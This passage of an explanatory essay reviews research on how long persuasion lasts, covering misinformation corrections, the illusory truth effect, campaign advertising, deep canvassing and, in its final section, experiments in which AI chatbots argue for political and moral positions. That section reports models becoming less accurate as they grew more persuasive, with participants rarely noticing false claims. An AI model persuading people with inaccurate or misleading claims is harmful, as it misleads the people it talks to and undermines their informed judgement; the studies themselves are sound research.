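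| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. When signs of arson came with it, the students explained the fire much as if they had never read about the paint. The arson gave them another way to account for the flames and explosions. Better memory for the correction does not explain the difference, since 75% of them recalled it, compared with 95% of those who had read the correction alone. They still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as other students who had read about them, so the new explanation had not removed the old one from their accounts.

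The same reasoning applies to Daniel and the salesman's electrodes. If a plumber says only that the demonstration was worthless, Daniel still can't explain the brown water in the glass. Once the plumber adds that the brown was rust from the electrodes, Daniel no longer needs lead to explain it.

An alternative cause doesn't have to be true to have this effect. The students couldn't check the story of the rags, and a plausible invention would presumably have worked as well. Someone could therefore use the same method to talk people out of a true explanation, by denying it and offering another.

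The experiments also suggest that how researchers ask about a belief affects how much of it they find. Across all three groups in the first 1993 experiment, about 65% of students referred to the paint or gas at least once without noting any correction. But when Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named those materials. The gap partly reflects the story, in which a fire captain suspects a short circuit. A student could blame the wiring and still think that paint had fed the flames. Still, direct questions can miss some of a false claim's influence. In the experiments where a second AI talked people out of conspiracy theories that the first had promoted, researchers used direct ratings of belief to measure the correction's success.

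### Why corrections fall short

Psychologists have three main explanations, which may all be partly right. The first concerns the situation model, a reader's mental picture of what happened and why. Once a reader has included the gas cylinders in that picture, removing them leaves the explosions without a cause. She may find the gap uncomfortable and keep the cylinders, or remove them only partly. This explanation fits the arson result well.

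Retrieval failure is another possible explanation. The reader stores both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. She may remember the correction when asked whether there was one, but not think of it when asked about the explosions. The high recall rates in the warehouse experiments therefore don't rule it out. This explanation resembles the dissociation account of the sleeper effect, with a correction in place of a distrusted source.

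If people rely on misinformation only because they fail to think of the correction, warning them should help. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, described the effect to people in detail before they read anything. People then relied less on the withdrawn claim, but still relied on it to some extent. A general reminder that the media don't always check their facts helped even less.

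The third explanation is that people doubt the correction. They may think the investigator was right the first time, or wonder why anyone would have mentioned paint if there was none. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) put that question, "Then Why Did You Mention It?", in the subtitle of *The Implications of Corrections*. Some continued belief may then be reasonable, since a careful listener should not completely drop a reliable witness's claim when an unreliable witness denies it.

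In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to separate these explanations by measuring people's mental pictures directly. They gave 435 people in Britain a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Another later said that there was no evidence for this and that the company's factory met all standards. Each reporter was either a journalist who had once got a story right or a blogger who had once misled readers. Half the participants learned this before reading the reporter's statement, and half afterwards.

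Participants answered nine questions after the accusation and again after the retraction, on topics such as the health risk and the likely legal consequences. The researchers scored how far the answers assumed that the company was guilty. The participants then spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning problems and *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they rated their agreement with several statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

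Participants whose answers still assumed the company's guilt more strongly just after the retraction tended to agree more with the accusation 45 minutes later (a correlation of 0.57). Among people who knew about the reporters in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the final belief, and a credible retractor weakened it by about as much. Among those who learned about the reporters afterwards, neither reporter's credibility had a detectable effect, even though they had this information well before the final questions. If credibility mattered mainly when people recalled the statements and weighed them up, the late information should have had some effect. The result therefore favours the first explanation, that people form a picture as they read and later judge from it.

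The experiment is inconclusive. Hey and colleagues grant that the people who learned about the reporters late may not have thought of them at the end. Both sets of questions covered the same event, so anyone who answers consistently would contribute to the correlation. Because everyone read both the accusation and the retraction, the experiment can't show how much of the accusation's total influence remained.

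Among people who knew about the reporters in advance, answers given before the retraction predicted final belief about as well as answers given after it, which the researchers had not expected. Hey and colleagues suggest that the retraction created a second version of the story without deleting the first, and that people drew on both. If so, a correction keeps competing with the original claim in memory.

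Participants who knew nothing about the accuser believed the accusation about as readily as those who knew that a good journalist had made it. It is therefore worth learning about a source before reading it. In Gruder's experiments on the sleeper effect, disclaimers that came after the message did work, at least at first, but they stated outright that the message was false, whereas learning that a blogger has been wrong before leaves open whether the blogger is right this time.

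### How much belief a correction removes

In many experiments like the warehouse fire study, a simple retraction has typically removed no more than half of the references to the false claim. One of the meta-analyses of corrections in general appeared to show that corrections of scientific misinformation do not work at all.

In a 2023 meta-analysis of 74 research reports on topics such as vaccines and climate change, the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science "were, on average, not successful". Later papers give the average effect as 0.19 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.131).

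The meaning of that figure depends on an unusual calculation. Suppose that people who hear nothing about a false claim rate it at 40 out of 100 on average, those who hear it rate it at 60, and those who hear it and then a correction rate it at 50. Researchers can compare the last group with either of the others:

what the correction achieved = 60 − 50 = 10

what the correction left undone = 50 − 40 = 10

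Chan and Albarracín gave the second kind of result a minus sign and averaged it with the first. In this example, the average is (10 − 10) ÷ 2, or 0, even though the correction removed half the effect of the misinformation. If the correction had done nothing, the average would have been (0 − 20) ÷ 2, or −10. An average close to zero therefore suggests that corrections remove about half the effect of misinformation.

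In 2025, L. H. Butler and colleagues objected to this "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types" and argued that other researchers were citing the paper as evidence that corrections barely work. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the combined measure in their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They argued that debunking a claim means showing that it is false, so a debunking that leaves much of the belief in place has not fully succeeded. They also aimed to study which conditions make corrections work better, and combining the two effects let them use all the experiments. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, while 45% had measured only how much the correction reduced the belief and 27% only how much of the belief remained.

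They also pointed to signs of publication bias. Researchers who study corrections seemed to have held back results in which the correction failed, and those who study lasting misinformation seemed to have held back results in which little of it lasted. The combined results looked more balanced, but opposite biases can have that effect without cancelling exactly, so this argument is weaker than the practical one.

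The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to describe it. The meta-analysis also reported that corrections by themselves produced a reduction of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), or about 10 points on the 100-point scale used for the sleeper effect. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and others, which was not limited to science, found much larger reductions of 1.14 to 1.33. Albarracín and a co-author have noted that people often already have beliefs about scientific topics, which may make corrections harder to accept.

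Chan and Albarracín reply that they never suggested that corrections had no effect, and that far fewer papers had misread them than Butler's team believed. But it was an easy mistake to make. In another paper, Albarracín and the same co-author had written of signs that people's defences made the effect of corrections "negligible". Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim without removing it.

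### Statements that seem truer the second time

A belief can also grow stronger without any argument for it. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) measured how long the effect lasts. They showed people in Britain 64 trivia statements that earlier tests had shown to be unfamiliar. Half were false, such as the claim that a galactic year takes 2,500 Earth years. Participants first sorted the statements into topics such as science or sport, without judging whether they were true. They then rated some of these statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did the same with other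 statements from the original list after a day, a week and a month. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom completed every stage.

| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Share of the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% |

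Reading a statement once, with no argument or evidence, still made it seem slightly truer a month later, though most of the effect had gone by then. The effect faded steadily, which counts against the idea that a statement gains credibility as people forget where they read it.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, found a less regular pattern across 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The overall effect was 0.37 standard deviations after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect was 0.46 when the ratings followed immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After they adjusted for other differences between the studies, the effect did not clearly decline with time. Henderson and colleagues provide the better evidence on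 this point because they followed the same people with the same procedure, whereas the studies in the meta-analysis differed in many ways besides the delay.

Repetition affects belief much less when people consider a statement's truth from the start. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.10 among people who had judged whether the statements were true when they first read them, compared with 0.42 among those who had done an unrelated task. When researchers identified particular statements as false at the first reading, people later rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones (−0.18). A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so they are only suggestive.

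Familiarity makes durability less informative because it helps true and false claims alike. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not significant once they allowed for other features of the studies. Suppose that, without any help from familiarity, 30% of truth-tracking persuasion and 10% of the rest would produce a lasting change of belief. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If familiarity preserves another 20 changes in every 100 of both kinds, it becomes:

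(30 + 20) ÷ (10 + 20) ≈ 1.7

Familiarity from one reading may well be too weak to preserve that many, since four-fifths of its effect disappeared within a month. Advertisers and politicians, however, repeat their claims. Henderson and colleagues point out that trusting familiar statements makes sense when most of what people hear is true. It stops making sense when someone chooses what to repeat in order to persuade.

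The continued influence experiments show that a false claim can outlast a correction that people have read and remembered, although most of the evidence described here covers an hour or less. When a belief survives correction, the person may have found the correction weak, or may have accepted it and gone on using the old claim for lack of a better explanation. Asking what they think caused the explosions would reveal more than asking whether they still believe the claim, which may not distinguish the two cases.

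## Television advertisements that faded and doorstep conversations that lasted

Researchers have also measured how long persuasion lasts in real political campaigns in the United States. Television advertisements for the governor of Texas won him support that disappeared within about a week. Ten-minute conversations on doorsteps in Miami changed people's attitudes for at least three months.

### A governor's advertisements

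*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with about $2 million of early advertising from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets (areas that receive the same stations), the researchers randomly chose when the advertisements would start and how often the television ones would run.

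The main television advertisement showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about the state's recent achievements. It ended, "I'm proud of Texas. How 'bout you?" Every day, interviewers asked randomly chosen voters in each market about the candidates without mentioning the advertising.

J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that Perry's standing was 4.7 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. The effect on opinion the following week was −0.2 points, practically zero. The radio advertisements gave more examples of what Perry had done but had no significant effect.

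In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock discusses two reasons such effects might fade. People may at first give the answer they think the researcher wants, or they may forget what they learned. The first is unlikely here because the interviewers never mentioned the advertisements. The second also seems a weak explanation because the advertisements gave viewers little evidence that they could later forget.

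### How to estimate a decay curve

The Texas results show that the effect faded within about a week, but not how much of it remained each day. Hill, Lo and colleagues estimated this for the 2000 presidential election in *How Quickly We Forget* (2013). They used interviews with about 12,000 people, a new sample each day, and records of the advertising in each person's area.

Suppose that George W. Bush out-advertised Al Gore by the same amount in two similar areas, but yesterday in one and three weeks ago in the other. If people in the first area now lean further towards Bush, the older advertisements have probably lost some of their effect. Hill and colleagues made this kind of comparison across many areas and days at once, using a formula that can be simplified to:

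effect on preference today = I × the sum, over all past days, of (advertising lead that day × share of its effect that survives)

I is the impact of an advertisement on the day it runs. The surviving share depends on the number of days since then (t) and a decay rate (d). The researchers tried several curves, including:

exponential curve: share surviving = e^(−d × t)

power curve: share surviving = (t + 1)^(−d)

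The exponential curve loses the same proportion every day, while the power curve drops quickly and then levels off. For each curve, a computer finds the values of I and d that best fit the interviews. The researchers' estimates of d give these surviving shares:

| Days since the advertisement | Presidential race, power curve | Presidential race, exponential curve | State and congressional races in 2006, exponential curve |
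|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 93% | 48% |
| 3 | 43% | 81% | 11% |
| 7 | 28% | 61% | under 1% |
| 14 | 19% | 37% | practically none |
| 42 | 10% | 5% | practically none |

The two presidential curves fit the same interviews almost equally well, but one implies that more than twice as much of the effect remains after a week. Hill and colleagues prefer a curve that drops quickly and then levels off, because a simpler analysis also showed a steep early fall. They estimate that half the effect disappears in about four days in the presidential race and in one to two days in the smaller races.

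These shares measure retention only approximately, because the researchers interviewed different people each day and did not control the advertising. Two checks support the general pattern. People who never watched television news showed no detectable effect, and an advertisement from the last day of the campaign affected the actual vote about 28 times as much as an earlier one.

Larger initial effects also faded faster. A two-to-one advertising lead moved preferences by about 2.5 points on the same day in the smaller races but only 0.5 points in the presidential race. This is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that debunking should last because it produces more very large changes, though that suggestion is about individuals and these figures are averages.

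An opinion can also seem durable because the persuader keeps sending messages, which Hill and colleagues point out turns short-lived effects into long-term ones. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people, found that three messages about climate change instead of one raised the durability of the effect after a week from 32% to 83%. But after eight weeks, only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded, however many messages they had seen.

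### Ten minutes on a doorstep

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County passed a law against discrimination towards transgender people. Two LGBT organisations feared a backlash and sent canvassers door to door to talk with residents. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the effect of these conversations.

The researchers recruited voters by post for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. They then randomly assigned the 1,825 people who completed the first survey to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. They invited the 501 people who came to the door, across both groups, to take the later surveys. People who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who don't, and the placebo let the researchers compare the two groups using only people who had opened it.

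The canvassers said which organisation they came from, asked for voters' views on the law and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with the experience of transgender people. At the end, voters said whether and how the conversation had changed their minds. Campaigners call this method deep canvassing.

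On a "feeling thermometer", which measures warmth towards a group, people who had discussed transgender people rated them about 10 points higher than people who had discussed recycling did. For comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Those who had discussed transgender people were still more accepting three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

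An advertisement in a presidential race might have lost almost half its effect by the time of the first of these surveys. Broockman and Kalla could have missed a similar early drop, so we can't calculate from their experiment what fraction of the effect on the day of the conversation remained, but a substantial effect lasted for three months.

The researchers also measured support for the law on a scale from −3 to +3. The two groups did not differ at first. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the six-week survey. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive.

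In the same survey, everyone watched one of three real advertisements attacking similar laws. Support fell in both groups, but the canvassed group stayed 0.40 points ahead. By three months, both groups had returned to their earlier level of support, and the gap was 0.30. The advertisement's effect seems to have faded while the conversation's lasted, in the same people and on the same question. But because every group saw an advertisement, the evidence that its effect faded comes only from comparing support before and after. The evidence for the remaining gap is also modest (p < 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction).

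According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), the journal *Science* had retracted an earlier study by other researchers after the study's first author admitted falsifying details, including the data collection. That study had claimed similar results for conversations about gay marriage.

### Taking out the stories

The Miami conversations included arguments, a definition, a video and personal stories, and any of these might have mattered. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) therefore varied the content in three further experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters.

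The first concerned unauthorised immigrants. In the full version, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. They listened without judging, then corrected misconceptions and gave arguments for policies that would help immigrants. The short version left out the stories but kept the corrections and arguments.

The table compares these experiments with the one in Miami. The effects are averages over all follow-up surveys and include people who opened the door or answered the phone but then declined to talk.

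| Conversation | Effect (standard deviations) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigrants, arguments only | 0.02 (not significant) | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video story | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 0.04 | 1 month |

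All the later effects were small. The full conversation about immigrants had an effect on policy views of 0.11 after a week and 0.08 at the last survey. An effect of 0.08 is about 2 points on the 100-point scale used for the sleeper effect. Still, the conversation raised the share of helpful policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33% on average. About three-quarters of the effect on policy views lasted through months that included the 2018 midterm elections, when President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants.

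The stories therefore seem to have been necessary for a lasting effect. The version with only arguments had no detectable effect even in the first survey, so the experiment does not show arguments persuading people and then fading. No one tested stories without arguments, so the stories may have worked partly by making voters more willing to listen to the rest of the conversation. At the last survey, the full version's advantage was clear only for policy views (0.07), not for prejudice (0.03).

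Later work suggests that hearing the story matters most. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested in *Listen for a change?* whether persuaders are more effective when they listen to people without judging them. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* reports that this listening improved the relationship but did not add to the persuasion. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested different uses of stories separately and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the group.

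### Why the conversations outlasted the advertisements

The contrast between Texas and Miami fits the idea that shallow messages fade and deeper ones last. Petty and Cacioppo's model would predict it, since the canvassers made voters think and the landscapes in the governor's advertisements did not. But the two experiments also differed in length, in what they measured and in subject, because choosing between candidates is unlike deciding how one feels about a group of people.

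*"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) offers a closer comparison. It tested television advertisements about immigration and discrimination against transgender people in a field experiment with 31,404 voters. Three of the advertisements hardly changed opinion, and the effect of a fourth was gone within a day, so the subject alone doesn't explain why the effects of the conversations lasted. Voters did remember a fact from one of the advertisements, whereas the American soldiers in the wartime film study forgot facts but kept some opinions.

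Personal contact isn't enough to make persuasion last either. Nickerson (2025) describes a large experiment in which volunteers telephoned voters for Barack Obama's campaign. The calls persuaded people for a time, but a survey 12 weeks later found no remaining effect.

Persuasion can also last without a conversation or an exchange of stories. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had people read opinion pieces, which moved their views on the issue by about half a point on a 7-point scale for at least a month. Stories may matter more when a stranger on a doorstep is challenging someone's feelings about a group than when a reader is considering a policy.

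### Learning something or being moved

It is hard to say whether the canvassers' persuasion tracked the truth, because feeling 10 points warmer towards a group is neither true nor false. But such feelings depend partly on beliefs about facts, such as how often transgender people face discrimination, and partly on a judgement about how much that discrimination matters.

On a favourable reading, the canvassers helped voters learn something morally relevant. In the video story, a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers intervened. A voter who has never imagined being in her position lacks information about what a law against discrimination would prevent. Remembering a time they were humiliated themselves may help them judge how bad such treatment would be. The canvassers were also open about whom they represented, and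 voters could reject the comparison. The evidence for perspective-getting somewhat supports this reading, because hearing what happened to another person is a way to learn about the world.

A less favourable reading starts from Kalla and Broockman's own account of why stories persuade. They cite research showing that people argue back less against a story than against an argument, and that absorption in a story puts them in "a less critical state of mind". The persuader also chooses the story. An opponent of immigration could tell a true story about a crime by an immigrant, and neither that story nor a sympathetic one would show how common such cases are. Remembering a stranger's kindness also gives people little evidence about whether a particular immigration policy would work.

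The canvassers also hoped that voters would state the new conclusion aloud in their own words. This resembles the self-persuasion of the students who wrote essays for a side the experimenter had chosen. The change would be expected to last under either reading, so we can't tell which is correct from the fact that it lasted three months.

### Using the method for other causes

A better test would be whether the method works equally well for bad causes. The existing evidence is limited. Kalla and Broockman mention an experiment with canvassing about abortion in which the stories failed to persuade, so personal stories don't work for every cause.

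Hertel-Fernandez and Porter (2021), in *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, adapted the method for a teachers' union in Iowa and tested it online with about 4,000 people. Some watched a video of a teacher describing the union's work, such as running a food pantry for needy children. Others watched the teacher and then wrote about a similar experience of their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's story improved people's opinion of unions with or without the writing exercise.

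But some versions also increased support for two policies that unions oppose: regular votes on whether a union may keep representing its members, and a rule that a union must get its members' permission before spending money on elections. In a second survey, people rated the permission rule 4.9 out of 7 for helpfulness to unions. Many people may therefore have thought they were supporting the teachers. The story made people feel warmer towards unions without teaching them which policies would help unions. A follow-up that measured only feelings would have missed this, however long the warmth lasted.

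Kalla and Broockman leave open what would happen if both sides of a dispute used the method. They suggest that the effects on policy views might cancel out, while people might still become more tolerant of their opponents.

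## AI political and moral persuasion measured weeks and months later

Researchers have had AI systems argue for opposite conclusions to see what happens when both sides of a dispute use the same method. The studies covered political positions in Britain, a US presidential election and a set of moral dilemmas. In each case, the researchers followed up with some of the participants between two weeks and ten months later.

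### One month after a political conversation

In the largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 42,357 people in Britain took part in at least one of three experiments. The researchers instructed 19 language models to persuade people of one of 707 political positions, some left-wing and some right-wing. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes.

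The one-month follow-up covered only people who had talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment. In conversations on ten positions taken from opinion polls, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in conversations on a much wider range of positions, 42% remained. The comparison included only people who had answered both times, so attrition can't have produced the drop. The immediate effect on opinion was about 9 points, which would leave between 3 and 4 points a month later.

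The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Of the eight sets of instructions the researchers tried, the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence. Those instructions moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing were less persuasive than giving the model no particular strategy.

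What made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

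The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. A model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes may just get more of them wrong, but the listener still ends up with the errors.

The article does not report whether the effects of accurate conversations lasted longer, although the researchers had both accuracy ratings and follow-up answers. This comparison would be very useful but would need care, because a topic with well-documented facts might produce both more accurate conversations and more stable opinions. Accuracy ratings would also miss claims that are true but misleading, which David Rand, a senior author of the project, warns about in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

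### Harris and Trump

Rand also worked on an experiment about the 2024 presidential election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned over 2,300 Americans (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about 2.3 points towards her.

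More than a month later, 84% of the participants answered again. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that about a third of the effect remained, and that this is a reason not to dismiss the first shifts as volatile.

The one-third figure is a persistence coefficient, which is based on each person's own change of opinion, as in the follow-up to the Charlie Kirk experiment. Lin and colleagues estimated it at 0.34 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44). It fell to 0.25 when they assumed that everyone missing from the follow-up had returned to their original opinion. When they compared the randomly assigned groups instead, 26% of the effect remained, which was not significantly different from zero.

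Lin and colleagues defend the coefficient with simulations in which it always matched the true rate of persistence on average. But the simulated people gave their first two answers without the random error that can inflate the coefficient in real surveys. The comparison between groups is therefore safer to rely on, though it's too imprecise to show much more than that some of the effect may have lasted.

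The answers about voting show how imprecise the estimate of persistence is. Taken literally, they imply that the effect on votes for Harris was almost unchanged after a month, while the effect on votes for Trump disappeared. Right after the conversation, people assigned to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people assigned to the pro-Trump model, and a month later the gap was 3.0 points. The corresponding gap for Trump votes fell from 2.2 points to 0.04.

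An automated fact-checker had rated the pro-Harris model's messages as more accurate, but the data are too weak to conclude that the better-supported persuasion lasted longer. Both gaps compare the same two groups of people, and each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points at the follow-up. The persistence coefficient was also lower for Harris votes (0.50) than for Trump votes (0.63), which suggests the opposite.

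### Up to ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments in which AI systems out-argued elite debaters. Those experiments also compared the AI systems with professional canvassers and members of the public. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. Of those who had discussed British policies, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

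| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (95% confidence interval) | Retention ratio | Approximate range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.26 |

The paper gives the ratios as 14% and 5%, presumably because the researchers divided unrounded numbers. The ranges in the last column come from dividing each end of the confidence interval by the immediate effect. They are a little too narrow because the immediate effects are also estimates. Even so, anywhere from about a thirtieth to a quarter of the AI's effect may have lasted. For the humans, the share may have been just as large, or zero.

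The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans at the follow-up (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). That gap is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the AI's effect was more durable, because the AI started 5.6 points ahead. If both had kept 15% of their effects, the AI would have finished about 0.8 points ahead (0.15 × 5.6), which is within the interval.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so uneven dropout does not obviously explain the result. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect of either the AI or the fundraisers on donations.

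The one-month and ten-month results suggest that political persuasion by AI fades quickly at first and then more slowly, as the effects of presidential advertising seem to. If 39% of the effect remains after 30 days (the midpoint of the two figures for GPT-4o), losing the same proportion every day would leave less than 0.01% after 300 days. A power curve through the same point would leave about 21%. The ten-month estimate of 15% is much closer to the power curve, although the two projects used different models and topics.

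### Should rapid arguments fade sooner?

Participants in these experiments had little sense of when they were being misled. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

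The AI's replies were long and arrived almost instantly, which may have given people less chance to examine the claims and think of objections. Citing Petty and Cacioppo's model, Hackenburg and colleagues reason that the AI's effects might therefore be expected to fade faster than the humans'. They report instead that the AI's effects retained at least as large a share of their initial size.

The first step of this argument is uncertain. A conversation ended automatically only after four minutes of inactivity, so people could take some time over a long message. They also rated the AI's arguments as weaker, and said they had learned less, when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. The long messages may have given people more to think about, in which case the model would not predict faster fading.

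The last step is also uncertain, because the follow-up can't rule out that the AI's effects faded somewhat faster. Suppose the true remaining effects were 2.2 points for the AI and 1.5 for the humans. These numbers, and the 0.7-point gap between them, fit all the confidence intervals. The AI would then have kept 17% of its original effect and the humans 21%.

If the argument is nevertheless right, it weakens the case for trusting durable beliefs, because hurried persuasion would last as well as the careful kind, and a belief's survival wouldn't show that the person had examined the reasons for it. Careful thought would have done little to screen out false claims here anyway, given how rarely people noticed them. Like the earlier project, the article does not report whether the effects of accurate conversations lasted longer.

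Hackenburg and colleagues also argue, more plausibly, that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if people were answering carelessly or telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Durability is good evidence that an opinion really changed, but it doesn't show how the persuader changed it.

### Two models with opposite moral principles

Facts may matter less when the question is mainly about values. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain play a refugee in a story told by an AI. Their support for helping refugees rose by 9.7 points, whereas an AI that corrected misconceptions had no significant effect. In a separate experiment with a follow-up after two weeks, the effects were weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.070).

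A smaller experiment found more durable changes. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up two versions of GPT-4o to reason from conflicting moral views. One used deontology, which judges acts by moral rules and duties, and the other used utilitarianism, which judges them by how much they improve people's overall well-being.

Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, saying whether a harmful act was appropriate in each. A week later they discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 124 who completed every stage and met the study's other requirements.

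In half of the dilemmas, the harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so the two doctrines conflict. In the other half the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both doctrines reject the act. The method, known as process dissociation, uses the two halves to give each person two separate scores:

utilitarian score = share of acts rejected when the doctrines agree − share rejected when they conflict

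duty score = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both doctrines condemn, but only five of the ten on which they disagree, has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a duty score of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. The published averages are on a different scale, centred near 0.

| Score and model | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
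|---|---|---|---|
| Duty score, duty-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty score, utilitarian model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, duty-based model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised people's scores for its own doctrine and did not significantly change their scores for the other. After two weeks, people who had talked to the duty-based model had kept 72% of the rise in their duty score (0.60 of 0.83). Those who had talked to the utilitarian model had kept 81% of the rise in their utilitarian score (0.68 of 0.84).

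These are not proper retention ratios, because the experiment had no neutral control group. Using each group as the comparison for the other gives 57% for the duty score and 83% for the utilitarian score, but that comparison isn't neutral either, since the other group had just heard the opposite case. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian shifts may be more stable, because only the duty score fell significantly between the last two measurements. But the duty score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, which is a small difference on which to base that conclusion.

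### Internalised is not the same as correct

Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of these shifts as a sign that people had internalised the arguments and not just complied, which would mean agreeing outwardly to avoid friction while privately keeping the old opinion. Someone who had only complied would have had little reason to repeat the new view two weeks later, when they were no longer talking to the model.

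Memory is another possible explanation, because participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time. Some may have recalled their previous answers or wanted to be consistent with them. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this problem, but they did not test participants on new dilemmas.

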